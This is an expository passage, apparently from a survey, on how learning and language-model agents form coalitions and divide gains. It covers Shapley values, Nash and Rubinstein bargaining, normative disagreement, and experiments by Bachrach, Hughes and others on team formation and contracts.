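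### Which team forms, and which equilibrium?

Another gap is how players choose their partners. Serrano writes that cooperative game theory mostly takes it as given that a coalition has formed, and his definitions concentrate on the case where all the players join. But the five-firm contract goes to a team of three or four. If two large firms and a small one form the team, their Shapley values of 6, 6 and 2.67 add up to 14.67, and the formula doesn't determine what they should do with the remaining 5.33. The Shapley value is best read here as an average over many negotiations, with some firms losing most of them. Models of group formation called hedonic games start with each player's ranking of the groups it could belong to, but leave out the bargaining over shares that would produce that ranking.

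Adding a protocol lets a theorist predict which team will form, but the resulting game may have many equilibria. Suppose two firms each write down a secret demand for part of $10 million. If the demands add up to $10 million or less, each firm gets what it asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. Demands of 5 and 5 are a Nash equilibrium, because a firm that asks for more ruins the deal and one that asks for less gets less. The same is true of any other pair that adds up to 10, such as 9 and 1. Two demands of 10 are also an equilibrium, like the deadlock among the three building firms. The definition of equilibrium gives no reason to expect one of these pairs over another. An even split stands out, like the card Schelling's players looked for, but many real negotiations have no such obvious midpoint.

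Even finding one equilibrium can be hard. Linear programming solves two-player zero-sum games quickly, but Bachrach and colleagues cite a proof that finding a Nash equilibrium in two-player general-sum games is "PPAD-complete". PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution always exists but may take very long to find. Solving one is like looking for a dead end in a maze of one-way corridors, where every room has at most one way in and one way out, and the starting room has only a way out. The walker must eventually reach a dead end, because there are finitely many rooms and the path can never return to a room it has left. But the maze may have more rooms than any computer could visit, and the walker has only a short program that works out which room comes next. "Complete" means that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in the class, so a method that was always fast would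 also solve all the others quickly. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

This hardness result is about the worst case. The five-firm game takes a few minutes to solve by hand because it has a known last round, which is also why Bachrach and colleagues could solve it. They could not solve their other environment, where agents move around a grid and set their demands as they go. The hardness result also weakens the equilibrium as a prediction, because if no known method can reliably find one in a large game, there is little reason to expect learners to reach one by trial and error. The Shapley value is also hard to compute when there are many players, because the number of orders in which they can join rises from 120 for five players to more than 2 × 10¹⁸ for twenty.

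### The Nash bargaining solution

Two players have no choice of partner, so they only have to agree on how to divide the gains. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) represents each possible agreement by a pair of utilities, *u*₁ and *u*₂, which measure how much each player likes it. The disagreement point (*d*₁, *d*₂) gives their utilities if they fail to agree. Players may also agree to let chance decide between two agreements, which makes the set of possible utility pairs convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

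Nash then asked which agreement satisfies four conditions. In modern terms, they are:

- Pareto optimality: no other possible agreement is better for both players.
- Symmetry: if the players' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: changing the units of one player's utility does not change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some of the agreements that the players would not have chosen become unavailable, they still choose the same one.

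The only agreement that satisfies all four is the one that maximises the product of the gains,

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂).

Suppose two companies can start a joint venture. The best possible agreements lie on the line *u*₁ + 2*u*₂ = 10, and both companies get 0 without a deal. Along this line, company 1 gives up two units of utility for each unit company 2 gains. Scale invariance lets us count company 2's utility in half-units, so that 2.5 becomes 5. The line then becomes *u*₁ + *u*₂ = 10, which is the same if the companies swap places, so symmetry gives them 5 each. In the original units this is (5, 2.5), the point on the line where the product of the two utilities is largest.

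The independence condition extends the result to curved frontiers. Nash took the point with the largest product and drew the straight line that touches the frontier there. If every agreement under that line were possible, that point would be the solution, by the argument just given. The real set of agreements is smaller but still contains the point, so the solution does not change. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) showed that the result still holds if individual rationality replaces Pareto optimality as a condition. Individual rationality requires an agreement to leave each player better off than no deal.

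In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can swap nine small possessions but have no money. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. Bill gives up the ball even though he values it more than Jack does, because he has few other ways to compensate Jack. If the utilities were dollar values and the two could also pay each other, Bill would keep the ball. The best trades would then create a total gain of $18, and a cash payment would leave each of them with a gain of $9.

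Changing the disagreement point also changes the solution. If company 1 can credibly threaten to leave company 2 at −1 when talks fail, the solution moves from (5, 2.5) to (6, 2), even though company 1 never carries out the threat. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cover such threats.

Nash explicitly assumed that the bargainers are equally skilled and that each knows the other's preferences exactly. Without that knowledge, a player may gain by lying. For example, Jack values the pen at 1 and Bill values it at 10. If Jack claims that it is worth 7 to him, the total gain from all trades appears to be 12, and an equal split appears to give each of them 6. Jack really gains 12, because the pen is worth 6 less to him than he claimed. But if he claims 11, which is more than the pen is worth to Bill, he keeps the pen, the real total gain falls to 9, and each of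 them gains only 4.5.

Designers sometimes solve this problem with mechanism design, choosing the rules and payments so that honesty is in each player's interest. Hao and colleagues give two standard requirements. No agent should be able to gain by departing from the intended behaviour, and the payments should add up to zero on average, so that the scheme needs no outside money. Mechanism design requires someone with the authority to set the rules, which two companies' agents meeting for the first time may not have.

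### When each side has its own idea of fairness

Nash's conditions are not the only reasonable ones. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares four well-known rules. The table applies each rule to the joint venture and gives one condition that the rule breaks, according to the paper's comparison.

| Rule | What it selects | Result for the venture | A condition it breaks |
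|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | largest product of gains | (5, 2.5) | more to share never hurts anyone |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | gains in proportion to the most each could get | (5, 2.5) | independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Egalitarian | largest possible gain for whoever gains less | (3.33, 3.33) | scale invariance |
| Utilitarian | largest total | (10, 0) | scale invariance |

The first two rules agree only because the frontier is a straight line. If a regulator forbids any agreement that gives company 1 more than 5, the Nash solution stays at (5, 2.5), since that agreement is still available. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (3.33, 3.33), because the most that company 1 could get falls from 10 to 5, the same as for company 2. Reasonable people disagree about whether a fair rule should take the lost options into account.

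Suppose company 1 insists on the Nash rule and claims 5, while company 2 insists on equal gains and claims 3.33. These claims would need 5 + 2 × 3.33 = 11.67, but only 10 is available. Each company asks only for what a respectable principle would give it, but if neither gives way, both get nothing. The disagreement is partly about units. If company 2's utility is counted in half-units, equal gains are (5, 2.5) in the original units, and the two rules agree. But the companies' choices alone cannot settle which units are right, because they look the same in either, which is the fact that scale invariance reflects.

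Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, and they tested how it affects learning agents. Their simplest game is an uneven version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to attend the same concert. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1; if both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2; and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. The utilitarian rule favours Bach and the egalitarian rule favours Stravinsky, while tossing a coin that both can see gives the largest product of expected gains. In the even version, where the payoffs are 3 and 2 or 2 and 3, every impartial rule recommends the coin, so the difficulty comes from the asymmetry in the uneven game.

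Agreeing to be fair may not settle a dispute, but it can rule out some outcomes. Suppose two players must choose between an agreement with payoffs of (15, 10) and one with payoffs of (1, 11). The second agreement has a lower total, more inequality and a worse result for the worse-off player, so a player who insisted on it could not appeal to any impartial rule.

The researchers used two learning methods that had succeeded in social dilemmas. In LOLA, an agent considers how its behaviour will affect what its co-player learns. The other method, a form of tit-for-tat, trains one policy to maximise a chosen measure of joint welfare and another to punish. The agent switches to the punishing policy when it detects defection. The agents played repeated matrix games and grid games in which they collect coins. The researchers compared self-play with cross-play, in which the agents had trained separately.

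In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the standard coin game, which have one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents typically still cooperated. In the uneven games, they did slightly worse if they had the same welfare measure and much worse if they had different ones. The repeated concert game shows this especially clearly because nobody can gain by going to a different concert, so there is no temptation to cheat. In the uneven coin game, some agents also mistook a co-player's attempt to even out the gains for defection and punished it.

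Stastny and colleagues then gave the tit-for-tat agents a set of acceptable welfare measures instead of one. When an agent sees that its co-player follows a different measure, it draws again from its own set, and it punishes only behaviour that fits no measure in that set. This greatly improved cross-play. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no measure in common.

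An agent that accepts either principle ends up following the one that a stubborn co-player insists on. In the concert game, if two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either concert and lose nothing while doing so, their average payoffs are 3 for the first player and 1.5 for the second. If only the first player is stubborn, the payoffs are 4 and 1. If only the second is stubborn, both players get 2, and if both are stubborn, they get nothing. These payoffs have the structure of Chicken, so choosing how flexible to be is itself a bargaining problem. The experiments used small games, a short list of measures that the researchers had picked, and agents that knew each other's rewards. They show that normative disagreement can block cooperation by itself, but not how often it would do so among agents that different companies deploy.

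### Deriving the solutions from bargaining rules

Game theorists have tried to connect cooperative and non-cooperative game theory through the Nash programme, which Serrano traces to Nash's 1953 paper. They look for explicit bargaining rules under which self-interested players reach the outcome that an axiomatic solution recommends.

Ariel Rubinstein's alternating-offers model of 1982 is the best-known success. The two companies take turns proposing an agreement until one accepts, and each round of delay multiplies their payoffs by δ, a number slightly below 1. Let *x* be what company 1 gets when it proposes, and *y* what company 2 gets when it proposes. Company 2 accepts δ*y* now, because refusing would bring it *y* one round later. Company 1 offers exactly that, so *x* + 2δ*y* = 10. By the same reasoning, when company 2 proposes, δ*x* + 2*y* = 10. The solution is *x* = 10/(1 + δ) and *y*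 = 5/(1 + δ). If δ is 0.9 and company 1 goes first, it gets 5.26 and company 2 gets 2.37. As δ approaches 1, the advantage of going first disappears and the result approaches (5, 2.5), the Nash bargaining solution.

The model also deals with the problem of many equilibria. Some Nash equilibria of this game rest on empty threats, such as a vow to refuse every offer below 9. Rubinstein considered only equilibria in which players would carry out their threats if they had to, which leaves just one outcome. In the companies' quarrel over fairness, this means company 1 can refuse to give company 2 its 3.33, because company 1 does better by waiting for its own turn. But this answer depends on the companies being equally patient. If delay multiplies company 1's payoff by 0.9 and company 2's by 0.8, company 1 gets 7.14 by going first and company 2 gets only 1.43.

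David Baron and John Ferejohn applied a similar approach to legislatures in 1989. In their model, a randomly chosen party proposes a division, and a majority must accept it. If the proposal fails, a new proposer is chosen at random. With three equal parties and very little loss from delay, each can expect 1/3 from another round. The proposer therefore gives 1/3 to one partner, keeps 2/3 and leaves the third party with nothing. Before the first proposer is chosen, each party expects 1/3, which is its Shapley value in the parliament with 49, 49 and 2 seats. The model also describes the team that forms and what each party actually receives. This result assumes that parties behave the same way in every round, whatever happened earlier. Without that assumption, patient members of a larger legislature can sustain almost any division.

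Serrano describes a protocol by Motty Perry and Philip Reny that gives the core a similar foundation. Anyone may speak at any moment, since a fixed order would favour whoever came first. The first to speak proposes a coalition and a division, and if all its members accept, they leave and the others continue. The stable outcomes are exactly those in the core, provided that the game and every smaller game among some of its players have non-empty cores. The five-firm game does not meet this condition. Bachrach and colleagues mention links between the Shapley value and equilibria in certain markets and bargaining settings, but these do not cover negotiation in general.

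Work in the Nash programme usually starts with a solution and looks for a protocol that leads to it. This is useful to designers who can choose the protocol, as Kraus and her collaborators could with their information servers. An agent that joins a negotiation under someone else's rules must instead find a good strategy for a given protocol, often without knowing what the others want or how long they are willing to wait.

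## Can agents learn to form teams by trial and error?

Bachrach and colleagues tested whether agents can learn to bargain through practice alone. They trained groups of five reinforcement-learning agents that started with no knowledge of bargaining, then compared the results with hand-written programs and with the Shapley value. Until then, developers had usually written negotiating bots by hand and had to rewrite them for each new protocol. Some researchers had already tried a Bayesian form of reinforcement learning on team formation, but it needed a great deal of computation.

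### Two ways to negotiate

Each game uses a "board" consisting of five weights and a quota of 15. A team can win if its members' weights add up to at least 15. The first team to reach an agreement shares a fixed reward, and everyone else gets nothing. All five agents can see all the weights.

An agent's weight predicts its bargaining power poorly in these games. For example, on a board with weights of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, any three agents can win, and so can a few pairs.

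| Weight | Agents it can win with as a pair | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 0.067 |
| 6 | 9 | 0.150 |
| 7 | 8, 9 | 0.233 |
| 8 | 7, 9 | 0.233 |
| 9 | 6, 7, 8 | 0.317 |

The heaviest agent has less than twice the weight of the lightest, but its Shapley value is nearly five times as large. The agents with weights 7 and 8 have equal power because each can win with the same number of partners.

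In the Propose-Accept environment, a randomly chosen agent proposes a team and a division of the reward, as in the negotiations of the five building firms. Unlike the firms, the agents don't know which round will be the last. After a refusal, the game continues with a fixed probability. If it ends, all five agents get nothing.

In the other environment, Team Patches, agents make no formal offers. They move around a 15 by 15 grid with several coloured patches, and each sets a demand, the smallest share it will accept. All the agents standing on one patch count as a team. The game ends as soon as a team has enough weight and its demands add up to no more than the reward. Suppose the reward is 7 on the board above. Agents 7 and 8 stand on the red patch and demand 3 and 4, so they have a deal. Agents 6 and 9 are on the blue patch with enough weight, but their demands of 4 each add up to 1 more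 than the reward. Agent 5 is alone on the green patch and can't win anything there. If no team has agreed after 100 steps, nobody gets a reward.

The agents learn independently, and their training does not reward a fair division or a high total. The researchers used a different learning algorithm and a different kind of network for each environment, so changing the protocol still took some engineering, but they did not have to write new bargaining rules.

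### Learners against hand-written bots

Bachrach and colleagues drew the weights at random from a bell curve centred on 6. With weights so close together, often any three agents can win but no two can, which gives all five equal power. They left out boards where all agents had equal power, since these cannot show whether an agent uses a strong position. They trained each group for 500,000 games on 150 boards and tested it on 50 others, so memorising what had worked on particular boards was not enough.

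There are two main bots for Propose-Accept. When proposing, the weight-proportional bot picks a random winning team that includes itself and divides the reward in proportion to the members' weights. When it receives an offer, it compares the offer with the share this rule would give it. The Shapley-proportional bot works the same way but uses Shapley values instead of weights. If a bot with a weight of 5 is invited to join agents with weights 6 and 7, its fair share is 28% of the reward under the weight rule and 15% under the Shapley rule.

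To compare a bot with a learner, the researchers trained many pairs of groups. In each pair, one group had five learners and the other had one bot and four learners. The researchers then compared what the bot earned with what a learner earned in the same seat, on the same board, in the group without a bot.

| Agent in the seat | Average share of the reward |
|---|---|
| Learner | 0.203 |
| Weight-proportional bot | 0.178 |
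| Shapley-proportional bot | 0.185 |

Both differences are statistically significant, and they persisted when the researchers raised or lowered settings such as the learning rate by 25%. Bachrach and colleagues write that the learner earns 10% more than the weight-proportional bot, but 0.203 is 14% more than 0.178. The learner earns about 10% more than the Shapley-proportional bot.

The learners' own average of 0.203 is more puzzling. Five agents who share one reward cannot average more than 0.2 each, so the figure must come from an uneven average over seats or contain an error. The excess is small, but so are the differences between the scores being compared. Five learners that always reach an agreement average exactly 0.2 however well they bargain, because one learner's loss is another's gain, so the bot's score is the informative one. A bot that earns 0.178 gets less than an equal share,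 and if every game ended in agreement, the four learners beside it averaged about 0.206.

The paper gives two accounts of how those four learners trained, and the difference matters. In their description of the learners, Bachrach and colleagues write that the learners trained only with one another and met the bots afterwards, with learning switched off, so they could not have learned to exploit a bot's weaknesses. In their description of the comparison, they write that each group, including those with a bot, trained together for 500,000 games. An additional experiment fits only the second account. The researchers trained learners beside a weight-proportional bot and then replaced it with a Shapley-proportional one, so that the learners would face a bot they had not adapted to. The new bot earned 0.188, slightly more than the 0.185 it earned beside learners that were used to it. The learners'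 advantage therefore owes little to familiarity with that particular bot. They may still have learned to exploit weaknesses that both bots share, because the bots differ only in how they define a fair division.

These weaknesses are serious. Both bots reject an exactly fair offer half the time, and each time they risk ending the game or being left out of the next team. They accept an offer that beats the fair share by a tenth of the whole reward only 62% of the time. When they propose a team, they may include partners they don't need. For example, a bot with a weight of 9 can propose a team of all five agents when one partner would be enough. Bachrach and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting the acceptance rule might improve the bots, and that a carefully built bot could beat the learners. They conclude only that the learners negotiate sensibly. They didn't compare the learners with bots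 in Team Patches, where a bot would also have to choose a patch and decide when to lower its demand.

### How the learners divided the reward

The researchers then asked whether groups of learners share the reward as cooperative game theory recommends. They measured the average share of each of the five agents on 20 boards and compared these 100 shares with the Shapley values. The two were strongly correlated, and most shares were close to the predicted ones. This held in both environments, even though one uses explicit offers and the other uses movement and demands. The agents were never told to be fair, so the match must have come from the alternatives each agent had. An agent with many possible partners loses little by refusing a low offer, so others learn to offer it more.

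The agents' earnings matched the Shapley value less closely on the boards with the greatest differences in power. Strong agents still earned more than weak ones, but the gap was smaller than the Shapley value predicts. The match improved when the researchers used weights that varied less and restored the boards where all agents had equal power. This is not very surprising, because when all five agents are interchangeable, each has a Shapley value of 0.2, and agents in almost any group of learners that doesn't favour a particular position will average about that.

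The learners may have divided the reward too equally on unequal boards because their networks could not work out who was strong, since calculating Shapley values is hard in general. To test this, Bachrach and colleagues generated 3,000 boards and trained a small network on most of them to predict the Shapley values from the weights, with the correct answers supplied. This network was smaller than the learners' networks, but it predicted the values well on boards it had not seen. They then repeated the bargaining experiment and showed every agent all five Shapley values throughout the game, but the learners still divided the reward too equally on unequal boards.

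Ignorance of their bargaining position therefore does not explain the agents' results. The researchers suggest that the agents may have failed to find strong strategies for this protocol, or that learning at the same time as four other agents led them to a different outcome.

The protocol could also explain the more equal splits, even if the agents played perfectly. In Propose-Accept, each agent is equally likely to make the next offer, whatever its weight. This evens out the shares if a refusal will probably end the game. When the five building firms had only one round, for example, a large firm's expected share was 0.22, below its Shapley value of 0.30. The agents may therefore be responding correctly to the rules, at least in part, and comparing their shares with the Shapley value alone cannot distinguish this from a failure to learn.

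People may also divide gains more equally than theory predicts when bargaining is complicated. This is the main hypothesis of *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025), which considers three parties that each get a default payoff if all proposals fail. A proposer has to offer more to a party with a high default, so it prefers a partner with a lower one. The party with the high default may misjudge this weakness as a strength and refuse low offers, which prevents proposers from exploiting it. Learning agents that refuse more often than they should would likewise prevent a strong co-player from exploiting them.

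### The effect of starting position

A characteristic function doesn't include distances, so the Shapley value is the same wherever the agents stand. To test whether position matters anyway in Team Patches, Bachrach and colleagues reduced the number of patches to two and varied the heaviest agent's starting point from right beside a patch to 10 squares away. The other four agents always started fairly close to a patch.

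When the heaviest agent started beside a patch, it could begin forming a team before the others and demand a high share. Its average share fell substantially as its starting point moved further away, because the lighter agents had time to reach an agreement without it. The same plausibly happens in real negotiations, where a powerful firm that hears about a contract late may find that two smaller ones have already signed.

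### What the experiments made easy

Agreements in both environments are binding. Once a team agrees, the program distributes the reward and the game ends, so no agent can break its word. The agents have to choose partners and agree on shares, but they never have to work together afterwards. Experiments that start without enforceable contracts show that such contracts are themselves a large help to learners.

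The agents also knew exactly how much each co-player could contribute, whereas a building firm might have to guess how many crews a rival can spare. The learners practised for half a million games, on boards that resembled the test boards and with co-players that developed alongside them. A firm that negotiates a few contracts a year cannot learn this way, although it might use an agent trained in simulation.

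Bachrach and colleagues add that training takes a lot of computation even for such small games, and that it may never settle on stable strategies, a common problem with independent learners. Still, the experiments support the conclusion that when agreements hold and everyone's contribution is public, self-interested learners can find reasonable partners and terms without a preprogrammed bargaining strategy, and their shares reflect their power much as theory predicts.

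### Later work on learned team formation

Later studies have changed some of these conditions, but they are hard to compare. Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* that research on coalition bargaining has no dominant set of test problems. Much of the experimental work uses small invented games or a single application, such as sharing delivery routes.

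Their own test problems replace the single agreement with a series of smaller ones, as in climate talks. Each player has a list of possible commitments, which are permanent once made. On each turn, one player chooses a partner and offers a deal that commits them to certain actions. The players care about different goals, each requiring a particular set of commitments, and they receive their payoffs only at the end. For some goals, half the commitments bring half the benefit, while others bring nothing until the last commitment is in place. In the second case, a player may have to accept a deal that looks bad by itself. The order in which a player approaches its partners becomes part of its strategy, whereas it barely mattered in Propose-Accept.

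Benac and colleagues tried three simple rules for judging an unfinished negotiation, along with two learning methods. One rule counts only the payoff so far, another treats the goals a player wants as if they will be met anyway, and the last allows for the possibility that others will complete harmful goals if they have reason to. None of the methods was best in every type of game. The score is the players' total gain compared with not negotiating, so it doesn't measure how they divide what they earn.

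*Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* (2026) studies agents that do not know in advance how much they will value working with each other, so an algorithm has to estimate this from data. An agent may also belong to several coalitions at once. These agents are closer to a firm choosing among partners it has never worked with. However, the two agents in any pair value their interaction equally, which removes much of the conflict over terms.

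In some work on coalitions, the learners have no conflict with each other, so they have to learn which grouping works but don't need to hold out for a better deal. In *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents control units fighting a common enemy in the video game StarCraft. They split into small groups during a battle, and the groups change as units are destroyed. For example, two units draw the enemy's fire while others attack from a better position. The method divides credit among the groups with the nucleolus, a rule that makes the largest complaint of any coalition as small as possible.

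### Language models choosing partners

Language-model agents can discuss possible teams before they have practised a particular game. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), six such agents formed groups to answer questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. Two ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. In each round, the agents considered whether to stay in their group or move to another, and one agent could move. An episode ended when nobody wanted to move, or after 30 rounds.

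The main measure was Nash stability. A set of groups is Nash-stable if no agent would rather join another group or be alone while the others stay where they are. A stable set of groups does not always exist. In an example by Guo and colleagues, a strong agent earns 0.85 alone and a weak one earns 0.25. Together they earn 0.63, which they must split equally, so each gets about 0.32. The weak agent wants to join the strong one, and the strong one then wants to leave.

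The researchers compared six ways of forming groups over 400 episodes each. Their own method, Coalition-of-Thought, is a prompt that guides an agent through the members' skills, how these complement each other, the likely results and the overhead of coordination before it states a preference. It involves no training.

| Method | Nash-stable episodes | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent states a preference directly | 41.8% | 0.72 |
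| Agent reasons step by step first | 58.4% | 0.75 |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 0.81 |

The prompt clearly changed what the agents did, but the stability figures are hard to interpret. Guo and colleagues define the value of a group of *k* agents as the average of its best scores in the three skills, minus a coordination cost of 0.15*k*¹·³. The members split this value equally. With the skill scores in the paper, each agent earns between 0.51 and 0.57 alone. The best pair earns only 0.38 in total, or 0.19 each, and larger groups do even worse. By this formula, the only stable outcome is for all six agents to stay alone, yet the average group had 2.1 members.

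The two can be reconciled only if the agents did not follow the formula. Guo and colleagues tested stability by asking the agents whether they would prefer to move, so the 73.2% counts episodes in which no agent said it would, even though some might have earned more by moving. Their theory predicts stability from consistency, which is how often an agent gives the same answer to a repeated question, and they point out that an agent that consistently prefers a worse group still contributes to stability. Average consistency rose from 0.64 with direct questions to 0.86 with Coalition-of-Thought.

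The number of agents is also in some doubt. The paper reports 73.2% for six agents and lower rates for larger groups, 64.8% for eight and 57.2% for ten. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), reports the same 73.2%, and the same figures for the other two prompts, for tests with 4, 8 and 16 agents. If both refer to the same experiment, at least one description is wrong. The rise in accuracy from 0.72 to 0.81 doesn't depend on the payoff formula and is probably the more useful finding, though it concerns answering questions rather than bargaining.

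### Stable groups and fair shares

Even a perfectly measured rate of Nash stability would not show that the agents had divided their earnings fairly, because the rules required equal shares and the agents could not negotiate them. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example that helps separate stability from fairness. Agents 1 and 2 can each earn 10 alone, and agent 3 can earn 4. Agents 1 and 2 earn 26 as a pair, a pair of agent 3 and either of the others earns 16, and all three together earn 36.

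Suppose all three work together and receive 12 each. No agent would gain by going off alone, so the group is Nash-stable. But agents 1 and 2 could leave together and get 13 each. Nash stability doesn't cover such joint departures, as Guo notes, but the core does. The Shapley value, which reflects each agent's contributions, gives 14.67 each to agents 1 and 2 and 6.67 to agent 3. This division is in the core, so no agent or subgroup would gain by leaving. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) states that the Shapley value is always in the core if the game is convex, which means that an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group within it.

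Many team-formation games are not convex, and in the parliament with 50, 25 and 25 seats the Shapley value was outside the core. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* concludes that, in systems with several agents, rewarding them by average contribution gives something to some agents whose help was not needed, while rewarding them by bargaining power gives nothing to agents that can stand in for one another. A designer has to choose between these effects and can't do so on the basis of a high rate of stability alone.

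### Language models negotiating the terms

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, the agents choose partners but have no terms to negotiate. *Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) simulates the talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders between the three parties that formed the government, so the agents negotiate a programme but do not choose their partners.

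The researchers gave copies of the language model Gemma 3 extra training on the parties' manifestos. The training rewarded answers that defended the party's position over neutral or opposing ones, because ordinary assistants tend to be too agreeable to stick to a political position. It did not reward the agents for winning concessions. In the talks, each party agent set out its demands on 22 policy topics, and a "formateur", the politician who leads the formation of a government, drafted a compromise and revised it over four rounds. The researchers traced each clause of the final agreement to a party, giving 3 points for a demand that was kept intact, 2 for one that was weakened and 1 for one that was merged with another party's.

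The nationalist party N-VA scored highest in all three simulations, ahead of CD&V and Open Vld. But the formateur, which drafted the agreement, was a copy of the model trained for N-VA, the largest party, with instructions to act as a neutral broker. It also received each party's Banzhaf index, which measures power by how often a party turns a losing coalition into a winning one. In early tests, a formateur without the party training favoured moderate parties, even though it had the same indices. Van Mulders and colleagues therefore chose the party-trained version, which respected the parties' relative power. N-VA's lead may be due as much to the choice of formateur as to how well its own agent negotiated.

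## Why do learners fail to form alliances, and what helps?

In the experiments of Bachrach and colleagues, agents could rely on their agreements because the program carried them out. Without that help, two learning agents often fail to form an alliance even when both would gain from it. Hughes and colleagues studied this problem in three-player games with a fixed total payoff, where two players can gain together only at the third's expense. Each ally is tempted to take what the other gives and return nothing. Hughes and colleagues call this social dilemma within a wider contest an alliance dilemma.

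Formally, a many-player game contains an alliance dilemma if fixing the policies of all but two players leaves a two-player game that meets the three conditions for a social dilemma.

To see how common such dilemmas are, the researchers generated 1,000 random games in which three players, each with two actions, compete for a prize of 1. If all three choose the same action, they share the prize equally. Otherwise, the player who chose differently gets a randomly set share, and the other two split the rest. The researchers then made one player "stubborn", meaning it ignored what the others did, and tried 11 fixed policies for it. In 54% of the games, at least one of these policies created a social dilemma for the other two players, and 12% of those dilemmas were strict. Dilemmas were more common when the stubborn player's choices were more predictable. The 54% isn't an estimate for real markets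 or parliaments, because the games were random and one suitable policy out of 11 was enough for a game to count.

### Odd One Out

In the game Odd One Out, a player whose choice differs from both of the others takes the whole prize. If all three choose the same action, each gets 1/3. Suppose player 3 always makes the same choice. Players 1 and 2 can match it or not, with these payoffs (player 1's first):

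| | Player 2 matches | Player 2 doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 matches | 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 doesn't match | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

If neither matches, player 3 is the odd one out and wins everything. Players 1 and 2 therefore want at least one of them to match. If each matches with probability *p*, independently of the other, their joint return is

(2/3)*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*).

The first term covers the case where both players match, and the second covers the case where only one does. The total is highest at *p* = 3/4, where each player gets 3/8 on average. They could get 1/2 each by taking turns to match, but they can't coordinate turns if each chooses independently at random.

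The two learners learn not to match. If player 2 matches with probability *p*, player 1 earns *p* by not matching and only *p*/3 by matching. Not matching is better whenever *p* is above zero, and equally good when *p* is zero, so each learner matches less and less often. This makes both options worth less to the other learner, but it never makes matching the better one. In the simulations by Hughes and colleagues, both learners ended up never matching, so they earned nothing and the player that did not learn won every time. Small differences in the starting policies or learning rates greatly changed the path to that outcome.

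Greed causes the failure in Odd One Out, while fear causes it in a companion game called Matching. In Matching, a player whose choice differs from both others gets nothing, and the other two get 1/2 each. Players 1 and 2 could shut out the stubborn player by both choosing the action it doesn't play. But a player who tries this alone gets 0, whereas one who copies the stubborn player gets at least 1/3. The learners ended up copying the stubborn player, for 1/3 each, unless they started as perfect allies.

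The problem arises even without a stubborn player. When all three players learn in Odd One Out, each drifts towards whichever action the others use less. Two of them eventually settle on the same action, and the third takes the prize.

### The Gifting game

Gifting is a slightly richer game that resembles trade. Three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On its turn, a player must give one of these chips to another player or discard it. After 15 turns, the player with the most chips wins a prize of 1, which is shared if players tie.

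If all three players discard all their chips, they tie and get 1/3 each. Two players who swap a chip can get 1/2 each. But a player who receives a chip and gives none back can win alone and get 1, leaving the giver with 0. These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Discarding every chip is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means no player can gain by departing from it at any point in the game, whatever has happened before.

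Three independent learners soon reached this equilibrium. Discards rose, gifts fell to zero, and every game ended in a three-way tie. Hughes and colleagues then replaced one learner with a simple program that copied whatever the first player did. The first player learned to give because the program returned each gift, and the two shared the prize. The learning algorithm could therefore learn to cooperate with a partner that reciprocated, but three independent learners never learned to reciprocate on their own.

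### Contracts that the game enforces

Hughes and colleagues next let the agents make contracts. On each step, an agent can offer a contract that names a partner, the action it wants from that partner and the action it promises in return. If two agents make matching offers, the contract is binding, and the game allows each of them only the action it promised. Each agent's neural network has one output for moves and another for offers, and training adjusts both using only the game's reward.

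When two agents could sign contracts and the third could not, the two consistently signed contracts to exchange chips and shared the prize. When all three could sign contracts, their rewards fluctuated during training as each tried to be in the winning pair. They discarded fewer chips than before, and across 50 test games, players who signed more contracts tended to collect more chips.

Blocking actions is a drastic form of enforcement, as the researchers admit, and real contracts usually allow time to perform. In a second version, an agent that signs has six steps to take the promised action. If it fails, it loses 1 point. Since the whole prize is only 1, even an agent that wins outright by cheating ends up with nothing. (Agents can also do the punishing themselves, as researchers have tried in the board game Diplomacy.)

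This version was harder to learn. An agent can avoid the penalty by keeping its contracts or by never signing any. Early in training, agents act almost at random and break most of the contracts they sign, so they learn that signing leads to penalties. They then stop signing before they have learned to keep contracts. Hughes and colleagues solved this by picking a random contract for two free agents during training and making each of them offer it with a probability of at least 0.5. This gave the agents enough contracts to learn that keeping one avoids the penalty.

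In test games without this pressure, the agents first signed contracts to discard chips, which were easy to keep but gained them nothing. Later they discovered contracts to exchange gifts, and pairs began to share the prize. They gave fewer gifts than under the binding contracts, probably because partners still sometimes broke the contracts.

The game program checks every action, imposes the penalty without error and, in the second version, requires beginners to sign. The agents still have to learn whom to deal with and what to ask for.

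### Contracts that move rewards

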